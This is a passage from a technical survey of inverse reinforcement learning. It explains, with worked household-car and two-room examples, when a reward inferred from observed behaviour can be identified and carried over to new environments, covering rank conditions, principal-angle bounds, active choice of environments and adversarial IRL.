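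The argument about transition laws extends beyond the usual models of choice to any behaviour that can be computed from action values, because action values depend on the reward only through its average over next states. It would probably still hold under a more realistic model of human choice. The argument about discount factors covers any model in which shaping leaves behaviour unchanged. That assumption is natural if agents discount each step of delay by the same factor, and less so if they don't.

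### Why a new starting state does no harm

Skalse and Abate say that transfer to a new starting state is trivial to guarantee. A policy gives a choice for every state, and the best choice depends on what can happen from that state on, regardless of how the agent got there. For example, a household that inherits a worn car should make the same choice about it as a household whose own car has worn out.

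This assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Skalse and Abate also assume that the agent can reach every state in the source environment. If a household has always replaced its worn cars at once, its past behaviour doesn't show what it would want to do if someone gave it a broken-down car.

### What "impossible to guarantee" leaves open

The theorems show that some pair of rewards fits the source behaviour equally well but has different best policies in the target. The true and inferred rewards need not be such a pair. In the two-room house, an algorithm that happened to return the true reward would succeed after any change, and one that returned the arrival form would succeed after the swap. How often real algorithms return a reward that transfers is an empirical question.

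Whether an inferred reward fails in a new environment depends largely on which rewards the observer is willing to rule out. Few people would believe that someone gets 50 when a door works and loses 450 when it sticks. Skalse and Abate sketch a probabilistic version of their analysis that excludes implausible rewards. Suppose the true reward very probably belongs to some set of plausible rewards, and the algorithm always chooses from that set. If no two rewards in the set can cause the failure, the algorithm's probability of success is at least the probability that the true reward is in the set.

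They also give a case in which the discount result does not hold. If only one transition ever carries a reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policy is optimal. This is why the two-room example needed the extra 0.7 for R. Without it, L would have remained the better action when the discount factor was lowered to 0.5, under both the true reward (with probability 0.62) and the arrival form (0.71).

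The 2023 results also use the strict test of identical optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead measures how much two rewards disagree, from 0 if they rank all policies alike to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It shows that for any observed behaviour and any change in the environment, however small, some pairs of rewards fit the behaviour but have a disagreement arbitrarily close to 1 in the target environment. A small change in the environment may therefore not lead to a small change in the best policy, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023.

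But those rewards must be more extreme the more alike the environments are. If the unreliable door works 89.9% of the time in the target instead of 89%, the rewards must be 500 and −4,500 to produce the same error of −5. The presumption therefore seems reasonable for rewards of limited size, which is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour could prove that transfer to nearby transition laws is possible.

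Finally, the theorems concern behaviour from a single environment. An observer who also watched the agent after the builder swapped the doors would see it choose L 29% of the time. The action-based rival predicts 71%, so the observer could reject it.

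## Does observing the agent in several environments settle the reward?

An observer who watches the agent before and after the builder swaps the doors can do more than reject the action-based rival. The agent's behaviour in the two houses gives two equations:

r(L) − r(R) + 0.9 × (r(X) − r(Y)) = 0.9

r(L) − r(R) − 0.9 × (r(X) − r(Y)) = −0.9

Adding them shows that the agent has no preference between the doors themselves, and subtracting them shows that a step in room X is worth 1 more than a step in room Y.

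The same idea works for softmax experts in general. Behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to shaping, but which changes count as shaping depends on the transition law and the discount factor. A wrong reward can fit the behaviour in two environments only if it differs from the true reward by a term that counts as shaping in both. An added constant always counts, so observing several environments can at best determine the reward up to a constant.

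### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ × (average of w(s′)) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average of w̃(s′))

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The left side uses the transition law and discount factor of one environment, and the right side uses those of the other. Each side is a shaping term, with −w and −w̃ as the potentials, so the condition means that the two environments have no shaping terms in common except constants.

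If two softmax experts share a reward and act in such a pair of environments, knowing both policies exactly provably determines the reward up to an added constant. With n states and k actions, the equation gives nk conditions on 2n unknowns, so most pairs should qualify if the actions' effects vary enough.

The car household's move to the coast is an example. With its four true rewards, the household replaces 3% of its sound cars and 69% of its worn ones at home, and 6% and 49% on the coast. Let A be the immediate reward for keeping a sound car minus that for replacing it, and B the immediate reward for replacing a worn car minus that for keeping it. Let d be how much more valuable it is to own a sound car than a worn one at home, and d′ the same difference on the coast. The logarithms of the household's odds then give four equations:

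| Choice | At home | On the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a sound car | A − 0.18d = 3.44 | A − 0.54d′ = 2.83 |
| Replace a worn car | B + 0.9d = 0.79 | B + 0.9d′ = −0.05 |

The numbers 0.18 and 0.54 are the discount factor times the chance that a sound car wears out, which is 0.2 at home and 0.6 on the coast. Observing the agent only at home gives two equations for three unknowns. Adding the coast gives the solution A = 4, B = −2, d = 3.1 and d′ = 2.2, up to rounding. Once the observer knows d, they can also compare the rewards for sound and worn cars, and they find that replacing either costs the same.

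### The rank condition

It is hard to check the definition of value-distinguishing directly, because it refers to all possible functions of the state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent calculation and proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In the compact notation of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, it is

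rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

|S| is the number of states. P⁰ and P¹ are the transition laws of the two environments, written as tables with a row for each combination of state and action and a column for each possible next state. E is a table of the same shape, with a 1 in the column of the row's own state and 0 elsewhere. γ is the discount factor, and if the two environments have different ones, each half of the table uses its own. The square brackets place the two halves side by side, which makes 2|S| columns. The rank is the number of columns left after removing those that are combinations of the others.

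Linear combinations of the columns in each half give all the shaping terms of that half's environment. Each row of a half sums to 1 − γ, so both halves can produce a constant, and the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, the environments also share a shaping term that isn't constant.

For the household, the table looks like this:

| | Home, sound | Home, worn | Coast, sound | Coast, worn |
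|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sound | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.64 | −0.54 |
| Replace sound | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep worn | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Replace worn | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The 0.28, for example, is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, because a sound car at home stays sound with probability 0.8. Subtracting the home columns from the matching coast columns leaves 0.36 and −0.36 in the top row and zeros below, so the coast adds only one new column. That column is not a combination of the home columns, because any mixture of them has a nonzero entry in one of the middle rows. The rank is therefore 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the household passes.

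Now suppose that the household drives a company car. Every January its employer hands out cars at random, regardless of what the household did with the last one. The car is sound with probability 0.75 at one firm and 0.25 at another. Keeping and replacing now have the same consequences, so their rows are identical:

| | Firm 1, sound | Firm 1, worn | Firm 2, sound | Firm 2, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
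| Sound, either action | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Worn, either action | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

A table with only two distinct rows has rank at most 2, so this pair fails. The household's choices show what it likes to do with each kind of car, but not whether it would rather have a sound one, because it never has any influence over whether the car is sound.

If keeping a sound car at the second firm raised the chance of getting another by even 0.0001, the rank would rise to 3. The observer could then identify the reward with perfect data, but with a realistic amount of data the extra information would be too weak to use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with angles that measure how different two transition laws are.

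The two environments may also differ only in the discount factor. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition then simplifies to requiring that any function of the state whose average next value is the same for all actions be constant. The original household meets this condition because replacing a worn car makes the household more likely to own a sound one next year. An observer could therefore compare a patient and an impatient family with the same tastes in the same town, provided that both discount factors are known. The impatient family gives less weight to the future, so the observer can use the difference in behaviour to work out how much of each choice is due to the future and how much to the immediate reward.

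### What no number of environments can reveal

The two-room house fails the rank condition, even though swapping the doors settled how the rewards of the agent's options compare. The agent always spends one step in the hall and then one in a room, so adding 5 to the reward for both rooms would not change its behaviour, however the builder arranged the doors.

Rolland and colleagues prove a general version of this. Economists call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's action. Typical examples are the weather and, for a small investor, market prices. If the state includes such a variable, observing experts in different environments cannot identify the reward, no matter how many experts there are, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.

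This is because the agent cannot control how often each value occurs. Suppose an analyst subtracts 10 from the household's reward in every rainy year. The household loses the same expected amount whatever it does with its car, so the subtraction doesn't change its choices in either dry or wet places. The analyst can still find out whether the household prefers to replace cars in wet years, but not how much it dislikes the rain.

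This doesn't matter for predicting what the household will do with its car in another climate, but it would matter for predicting whether the household would pay to move to a drier region, because that choice would affect how much rain it gets.

### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Rolland and colleagues also show that an observer can predict behaviour in a third environment from behaviour in two others exactly when watching an expert in the third would rule out no further rewards. Every reward that fits the two observed policies then leads to the right policy in the third. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards leads to a wrong policy there. The test again compares ranks, now using a larger table that includes the third environment.

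In their 100 trials with random transition laws, 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum, so two experts identified the reward. Two experts were also enough on a grid of 100 squares where the agent's moves sometimes go astray, whether they differed in how often this happened or only in their discount factors.

Adding wind to the grid made full identification impossible, because the wind is exogenous. Rolland and colleagues compared experts who had faced different mixtures of wind directions. Each of the first four experts narrowed the set of possible rewards, but additional experts did not narrow it further. The reward inferred from four experts produced the right policy for new mixtures of wind, although it still differed from the true reward. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on the number of possible wind directions.

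Another test used a standard model from corporate finance, in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. Identifying the reward would have required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. Even so, behaviour at two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict the firm's investment at a volatility of 0.6.

In all these experiments the algorithm received the exact policies and transition laws, so the results confirm the algebra but are not evidence that the method works on a limited record of behaviour.

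Rolland and colleagues prove that experts with two different discount factors allow predictions for a third in the same environment if taking some action before or after any other action leads to the same probabilities. In other environments the prediction can fail, and they give an example with three states and two actions.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that an inferred reward can give exactly the right policy under every transition law close to the source, and under any safety limits on the agent's behaviour, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. This holds no matter how narrowly "close" is defined. They prove it by finding two transition laws near the source such that any reward that differs from the true reward by anything other than a constant fails under at least one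 of them.

This is consistent with the results with wind, because a new mixture of wind directions is a restricted kind of change in which the agent still has no influence over the wind. The theorem requires the reward to work for *full-dimensional* sets of transition laws, in which every probability can vary a little independently of the others. Such a set includes laws under which the agent's movements slightly affect the wind, so its preferences about the wind would start to affect its behaviour. Whether an analyst needs full identification therefore depends on which changes are realistic.

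The theorem accounts for safety limits because they can hide part of the reward. In an example from the same paper, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options with rewards of 0 and 2. Without restrictions it would take the better one 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits it to 75%. An observer who overlooks the rule infers a difference of 1.1 instead of 2, while one who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

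### Letting the observer design the environments

Without the softmax assumption, two environments are usually far too few, because a perfect maximiser's choices constrain the reward through inequalities rather than equations. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an observer could learn from such an agent by choosing its environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

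If the observer can create any transition law, a short series of experiments is enough. The observer starts with a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. One experiment tests all the pairs at once, and repeating it with the winners finds the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst.

For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α in the next experiment if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if not, halving the range of possible values each time. When the agent is indifferent, the state's reward is 1 − α, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The number of experiments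 grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it is about 20.

These experiments leave both the scale of the reward and an added constant undetermined, and they cannot rule out a reward of zero everywhere. Observations of a softmax expert with a known temperature leave only the constant undetermined.

Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh simulated one who could only add walls to a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. Their algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, even the best method was off by more than 5.

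*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how to also determine the scale, by adding known rewards to the person's unknown ones. Suppose someone can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0, and an added reward of 3 is just enough to make them stay. Their own reward for the state must then be −3. The observer can search for these added rewards in all states at once, so the number of demonstrations depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of states.

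They also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. For each task, the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one if the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance. The learner keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains every reward still possible and bases its proposals on the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the remaining half in a smaller one.

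Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of corrections has a limit, whatever the sequence of tasks. With 10 unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their worst-case bound is about 1,065. They also show that, for any method, some sequence of tasks requires a number of corrections at least proportional to the number of unknown rewards. The learner may never identify the reward. For instance, if the same task keeps coming up, the learner can find out what to do from one demonstration but learn nothing more about what the person wants.

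### One reward in every environment

All these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment, apart from any additions the observer knows about. A mouse that is hungry in one maze and thirsty in the next violates this assumption, and the observer may not notice.

Suppose that the coast road makes driving more enjoyable, so that a year of keeping a sound car is worth 1 there instead of 0. The household then replaces 3% of its sound cars and 67% of its worn ones on the coast. An analyst who assumes a single reward will find one that fits the behaviour in both places perfectly:

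| | Keep sound | Replace sound | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward at home | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| True reward on the coast | 1 | −4 | −2 | −4 |
| Inferred reward | −0.5 | −4 | −1.72 | −1.22 |

The rank condition holds, so this is the only solution up to a constant, and the analyst has good reason to trust it. But it implies that the household would rather pay for a replacement than drive a worn car for a year, which is false in both places. For an inland town where cars rust just as fast but the roads are dull, it predicts that the household will replace 67% of its worn cars, while the correct figure is 49%.

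The assumption that the reward is the same in every environment can fail even if tastes stay the same. If the household assigns a reward of −5 to a car wearing out, then keeping a sound car has an average reward of −1 a year at home and −3 on the coast. The reward for that state and action differs because a sound car is more likely to wear out on the coast.

Sometimes the problem will be visible in the data, because no single reward fits both policies. With n states and k actions, two policies supply 2n(k − 1) independent frequencies, while a reward known up to a constant consists of nk − 1 numbers. If the rank condition holds, this leaves (k − 2)n + 1 frequencies for testing the assumption of a single reward, or 31 with ten states and five actions. The household's behaviour provides only one. The coast road passes that test because it changed the reward only for keeping a sound car, which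 is also the only choice whose consequences differ between the two places.

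## How well does a reward estimated from limited data carry over?

The previous section's results on several environments assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. A real observer has only a finite record of behaviour and can find only a reward under which that behaviour is nearly optimal. This reward can be badly wrong even when two environments satisfy the rank condition for determining the reward.

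### A reversed reward that fits almost perfectly

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show this with an example that has two states and two actions. In a version with company cars, a car is either sound or worn, and each year the driver either keeps it or replaces it. The driver receives a reward of 1 for each year with a sound car and 0 for each year with a worn one, and replacing a car costs nothing. At the first firm, the driver has a 25% chance of a sound car each January, regardless of the previous car's condition or whether the driver replaced it. At the second firm, the chance is 75%, except that a driver who keeps a worn car has a slightly lower chance, say 74%.

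Suppose an analyst infers the true reward with its sign reversed, so that a sound car is worth −1. At the first firm, the driver's choice has no consequences, so the driver replaces half of all cars under either reward. At the second firm, the driver replaces 50.2% of worn cars under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed one. These two firms satisfy the rank condition, so exact knowledge of both policies would rule out the reversed reward. But an observer would need about 50,000 choices by drivers with worn cars for the difference between the two rates to reach two standard errors.

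At a third firm, sound cars never wear out. A worn car stays worn if the driver keeps it, and the driver gets a sound one by replacing it. With the true reward, a driver replaces a worn car 79% of the time each year. With the reversed reward, the figure is 4%. A driver who starts with a worn car and acts on the reversed reward loses 9.6 in total value, while one who starts with a sound car loses nothing. If both starts are equally likely, the average loss is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula they print for the third environment puts the choice in the other state, which would give a loss of only about 1.1.)

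### How different are two environments?

The first two firms pass the rank condition, even though they are almost useless together. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this condition with a measure based on angles, which shows the problem.

A reward function in this example consists of four numbers, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. An environment's shaping terms are the directions in which the reward can move without changing behaviour in that environment. With two states, and ignoring added constants, each firm has only one such direction. The angle between the first two firms' directions is 0.37 degrees.

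The reversed reward differs from the true one by a vector of length 2 exactly along the first firm's shaping direction. In any other environment, only the part of this error perpendicular to that environment's shaping direction affects behaviour. The length of that part is 2 times the sine of the angle between the two shaping directions.

| Environment | Angle between the error and the shaping direction | Part of the error that affects behaviour |
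|---|---|---|
| First firm | 0° | 0 |
| Second firm | 0.37° | 0.013 |
| Third firm | 49° | 1.51 |

With more states, each environment has many shaping directions, and a pair of environments has several *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between a shaping direction from one environment and a shaping direction from the other. It is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping in every environment. Each later angle is the smallest one between directions at right angles to those already used. The second angle is zero exactly when the rank condition fails.

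An analyst can compute these angles from the transition laws and discount factors before collecting any demonstrations. If the analyst has to estimate the transition laws, the computed angles will also contain error, which could easily be larger than an angle of 0.37 degrees.

Similar transition laws always have small principal angles, but very different laws can have small angles too. Without the exception for kept worn cars, every angle between the first two firms would be zero, even though sound cars are three times as common at the second. Watching drivers at both firms would then reveal no more about the reward than watching them at one, but a reward inferred at either firm would transfer perfectly to the other.

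### Two guarantees

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove one guarantee for a pair of sufficiently different environments and another for a single environment. Both assume that the expert visits every state with some minimum frequency, and both measure loss per step, meaning the total discounted loss multiplied by 1 − γ.

Suppose two experts share a reward, and each expert's behaviour is within δ of optimal under the inferred reward. The best policy for the inferred reward is then within ε of optimal under the true reward, for any transition law whatever, where

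ε = δ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle between the two source environments, and η and σ are constants that depend on the size of the problem and on how the experts choose.

The proof has three steps. First, if an expert's behaviour is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, that reward must be close to the true one apart from shaping, and how close depends on the constant σ. In a diagram, each environment confines the inferred reward to a narrow strip around a line. Second, the inferred reward must lie where the two environments' strips cross. This overlap is small if the strips cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel, in which case its far end can be a long way from the true reward. Trigonometry gives the factor 1/sin(θ₂/2). Third, a reward that is close to the true one apart from a constant leads to a small loss in every environment,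 and how small depends on η.

Two environments at right angles contribute a factor of 2 to the error, compared with about 98,000 for the first two firms, which are 0.37 degrees apart. Even if keeping a worn car at the second firm always led to another worn car, the angle would only reach 36 degrees, and the factor would be about 11.

With demonstrations from a single environment, the bound on the loss in a given target environment is

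ε = (2/η) × max(2δ/σ, D² sin²θ)

where θ is the largest principal angle between source and target, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the analyst is willing to consider. More data reduces the first term in the brackets but not the second. To reduce the second, the analyst must choose a target more like the source or rule out some rewards in advance.

### The price of a guarantee

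The constants in these bounds are very large. For softmax experts, the first bound contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and λ the temperature. With rewards between −1 and 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. For a problem with two states, two actions and equally likely starting states, the complete formula multiplies δ by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸, even if the two source environments are at right angles.

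The exponential appears because a softmax expert hardly ever takes very bad actions, so its behaviour reveals little about their rewards. A lower temperature makes this worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider experts that choose actions using a formula based on Tsallis entropy, where the probability of a bad action falls more slowly as the action gets worse. This removes the exponential, but the factor for the same small problem is still about 3.5 trillion.

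No one could collect enough demonstrations to use such a guarantee, because the number required grows with 1/δ². However, these are worst-case bounds, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how much they can be improved. For now, their practical value is in showing what the error depends on.

A simulation supports that part. An agent moves on a grid of 36 squares, where a wind sometimes pushes it one square further. There are two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, so a stronger wind makes the second principal angle larger. The algorithm starts from a random reward and computes the best policy for it in each environment. It then raises the reward for moves the experts make more often than these policies do, lowers it for moves they make less often, and repeats.

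Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the inferred rewards under a south wind and on a calm grid where the controls had been rotated, so that the action for "right" moved the agent down. In both tests, stronger winds in the source environments led to better transfer. When the winds were weak, the inferred reward depended heavily on the random starting point, as expected if the demonstrations hardly constrain part of the reward. The method also needed a lot of data for such a small grid, with experiments using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of 100 moves each.

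### Choosing where to watch

An observer who could choose where to watch the company-car drivers would choose the third firm. The true reward predicts that drivers there replace 79% of worn cars, while the reversed reward predicts 4%. Observing a handful of them would therefore be enough to tell the two rewards apart, which was barely possible with 50,000 choices at the second firm.

Villin and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that demonstrations are hard to obtain but the environment is easy to change, as in a driving simulator where the operator can make the road icy at will but each demonstration takes a skilled driver's time. After each demonstration, the observer chooses an environment from a fixed list and requests the next demonstration there.

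The algorithm measures how much an environment would reveal about a possible error in the reward. For each demonstration, it considers only the change in reward that the error would cause, and adds up how much better or worse the expert's actions are than the expert's average action. It squares the total, averages over demonstrations and divides by the temperature. If the error is a shaping term, the result is zero, because shaping makes all actions in a state equally better or worse. The algorithm then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the errors it has the least information about so far.

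The calculation depends on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know, so the algorithm uses its current estimate instead. The theoretical version first cycles through all the environments to make sure this estimate is good enough. After this warm-up, the bound on the worst loss in any listed environment is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't grow with the number of environments, whereas the bound for continuing to cycle through them does.

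For an environment that is *not* on the list, Villin and colleagues split the bound into two parts:

loss ≤ (a part that shrinks with the number of demonstrations) + (a bias that does not)

The bias comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the listed ones, such as the household's dislike of rain. Choosing well among the listed environments reduces only the first part of the error. To reduce the bias, the observer has to put different environments on the list.

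### When copying beats an inferred reward

Villin and colleagues tested the method on the random decision problems described in the first section. For each run, they built a list of ten environments. In some lists the environments differed from one another by about the same amount, and in others the amount varied widely.

One of the competing methods was environment design, from a 2024 paper by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis. It collects demonstrations in the environments where the current reward estimate is expected to do worst. Villin and colleagues report that this produced more transferable rewards than picking environments at random, but that it has no guarantee and needs far more computation to choose each environment. The table gives the worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

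| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy imitating experts in varied environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copied policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inferred reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
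| Adversarial imitation, one environment (GAIL) | 26.62 | 96.06 |

On both kinds of list, a reward inferred in one environment did worse than a copied policy. This contradicts the usual argument for inferring rewards, but behaviour in one environment can't show which of the rewards that fit it is correct. Copying a policy amounts to using the policy's logarithm as the reward, and that reward also fits the behaviour. So the comparison is in effect between two rewards that explain the demonstrations about equally well. Both contain shaping terms that are wrong for the new environment, and the data give no reason to expect the inferred reward to have the smaller error.

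Planning probably makes errors in the inferred reward more harmful. If the inferred reward overrates some state, an agent that plans ahead will steer towards that state for all 100 steps of an episode, whereas a copied policy does not plan. The new environments were also fairly favourable to copying, because each action typically scattered the agent over several of the 20 states, so steering well gained less reward than it would in a more predictable environment.

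On lists of environments that differed evenly from one another, demonstrations from ten environments reduced the loss from 18.18 to about 3, and it hardly mattered how the observer chose among them. On the uneven lists, taking each environment in turn gave a loss of 19.59, barely better than copying a policy from a single environment. Active choice reduced the loss to 12.63 because the observer concentrated on a few environments that were informative about most of the others, plus the one least like the rest.

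The principal angles on the evenly different lists also show that comparing environments two at a time can be too pessimistic. The second angle between two environments averaged only 0.03 radians, or less than 2 degrees, so a typical pair would not have been enough to determine the reward in practice. Ten environments together did much better, presumably because some helped determine parts of the reward that others did not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that their bound may be loose for more than two experts.

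On the uneven lists, using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up that the theory requires raised the worst loss on the listed environments by only about 15%, but using all of them roughly tripled it.

### What an unsolvable maze reveals

A second experiment used 100 mazes of 49 squares. Three of the squares were goals where the expert received a reward for waiting. The expert could move in four directions or wait, and the observer had to estimate a separate reward for each action in each square. In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal.

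Actively choosing mazes, without a warm-up, achieved with 20 demonstrations what taking them in turn achieved with 100. The method often chose mazes that the expert could not solve, which seems odd because an expert who can't reach a goal can't show how good the goals are.

In an open maze with no goal in reach, the expert wanders at random, choosing all five actions equally often. If any reachable square were better than the others, the expert would tend to move towards it and stay there, so the wandering shows that all these squares are worth the same. This determines many unknown rewards at once. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, and the demonstration reveals little about the squares off the route.

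The drivers at the first firm also chose at random, but their choices had no effect on the next car, so their behaviour was no evidence of whether they liked sound cars. In the maze, moves determine where the expert ends up, so indifference between moves is evidence of indifference between places.

The observer needs to adapt as the demonstrations come in. Villin and colleagues also tried a version that chose all the mazes before seeing any behaviour, and it did worse than taking them in turn.

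### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

So far the analyst has inferred a reward and then planned with it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether doing both at once is better. They assume the analyst has demonstrations from the source environment and a record of states and actions, but not rewards, from the target environment. An anchor, here an assumed reward for one of the actions, selects a single reward from the feasible set.

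The analyst has to solve an equation for the value of each action in the source environment, and can usually do so only approximately. Suppose the equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, and the algorithm returns 9.5. Substituting 9.5 into the right-hand side gives 9.55, so the two sides differ by only 0.05, although the answer is off by 0.5. An analyst who works in sequence calculates the reward from 9.5, then plans for the target environment as if that reward were correct.

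Dividing the remaining discrepancy of 0.05 by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.5, and adding this to 9.5 gives the correct answer, 10. Hao and colleagues prove that solving the source and target equations together builds this kind of correction into the target equation, so small discrepancies in the source no longer affect the result directly. The correction can't help if the equation itself is wrong. For example, misjudging the source environment's transition law makes both methods less accurate.

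They compared the two methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its transition law, discount factor and temperature. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each. The value error is the average squared error in the estimated value of a patient's state.

| Target temperature | Policy loss, in sequence | Policy loss, jointly | Value error, in sequence | Value error, jointly |
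|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Joint estimation reduced the value error by roughly 90% but improved the policy by only 1 to 4%. Value estimates can become much more accurate with little change in the policy, because an estimate that is too high by the same amount for every treatment leaves the choice of treatment unchanged. Joint estimation would therefore be much more useful to a hospital for forecasting how well its patients will do than for choosing their treatment. The advantage was largest when source data were scarce, and it persisted when Hao and colleagues increased the difference between the source and target transition laws about sixfold.

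A third method started from the sequential solution and then learned a joint correction to it. At a target temperature of 0.05, its policy loss was again 0.168 and its value error 6.4, so it transferred as well as full joint estimation. Yet the squared error in its inferred reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the sequential method and 4.8 for full joint estimation. Good performance in one target environment is therefore weak evidence that the reward is accurate, and this reward could perform poorly in another environment.

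In this experiment, Hao and colleagues used the same anchor to define the true reward and to estimate it, so the anchor was guaranteed to be correct. The errors in the table therefore come from limited data and imperfect fitting, and a wrong anchor would add to them.

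## Can assumptions about the reward replace a second environment?

An analyst who observes an agent in only one environment can still narrow the feasible set by making an assumption about the reward. Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined, and the assumption has to determine those numbers. Machine learning researchers have often assumed that the reward depends only on the state, while economists usually assume they know the reward of one action. Some roboticists have recently assumed instead that related environments share a structure that a neural network can find.

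### A reward that depends only on the state

In the two-room house, an analyst who assumes that rewards never depend on the action rules out the rival reward for choosing door L. The observed probability of 0.711 then fixes the difference in reward between the two rooms at 1, which is enough to predict the agent's behaviour after the builder swaps the doors.

Fu and colleagues built this assumption into a method they called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. An imitator acts in the environment, and a classifier estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the imitator:

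D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π is the imitator's policy and f is a learned score for the move. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the imitator so that the classifier makes more mistakes. Once the imitator behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can do no better than chance, so D is 1/2 for every move and f equals the log of the expert's policy.

Used as a reward, that score would only reproduce the old behaviour, so AIRL splits it into two parts:

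f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the analyst keeps the first term, g, as the reward and discards the other two, which are potential shaping.

In the hall of the two-room house, f is −0.341 for L and −1.241 for R. The difference, 0.9, must equal 0.9 × (h(X) − h(Y)), so h is 1 higher in room X than in room Y. The agent has only one action in each room, so f is log 1 = 0 in both. Therefore g(X) − g(Y) = h(X) − h(Y) = 1, the true difference in reward between the rooms. If g could also depend on the action, splitting f into g and h would achieve nothing, because g could equal f with h zero everywhere.

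Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. The environment must also be *decomposable*, meaning that the sum of a function of the present state and a function of the next state determines both functions up to a constant. Two state-only rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by a shaping term, which must be the same for every action in a state. So if two actions in the same state lead to states A and B, the potential must be equal in A and B. When such links connect all the states, the potential is constant.

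According to a second theorem in the same paper, a reward that works under all transition laws must depend only on the state. This conclusion can hold only if the true reward depends only on the state. For example, if a household dislikes paying for cars, its true reward depends on its actions, and that reward still gives the right behaviour under all transition laws.

### The ant with disabled legs

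Fu, Luo and Levine first tried the method on randomly generated problems with 4 actions and 16 states, only one of which carried a reward, and recovered the true reward exactly. They then tested transfer in two simulations, described on the project's web page. In one, a point had to reach a goal by going round a wall that had moved since training. The other used a four-legged robot called the ant. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations by an intact ant, then disabled and shortened its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

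Rawat and Rust report that the damaged ant developed a new crawling gait. An ant trained with GAIL, which imitates the expert without recovering a reusable reward, failed completely. Both tasks suit the state-only assumption because success depends mainly on where the point or the robot ends up. A task in which effort or expense matters would be a harder test.

### When actions have the same effect

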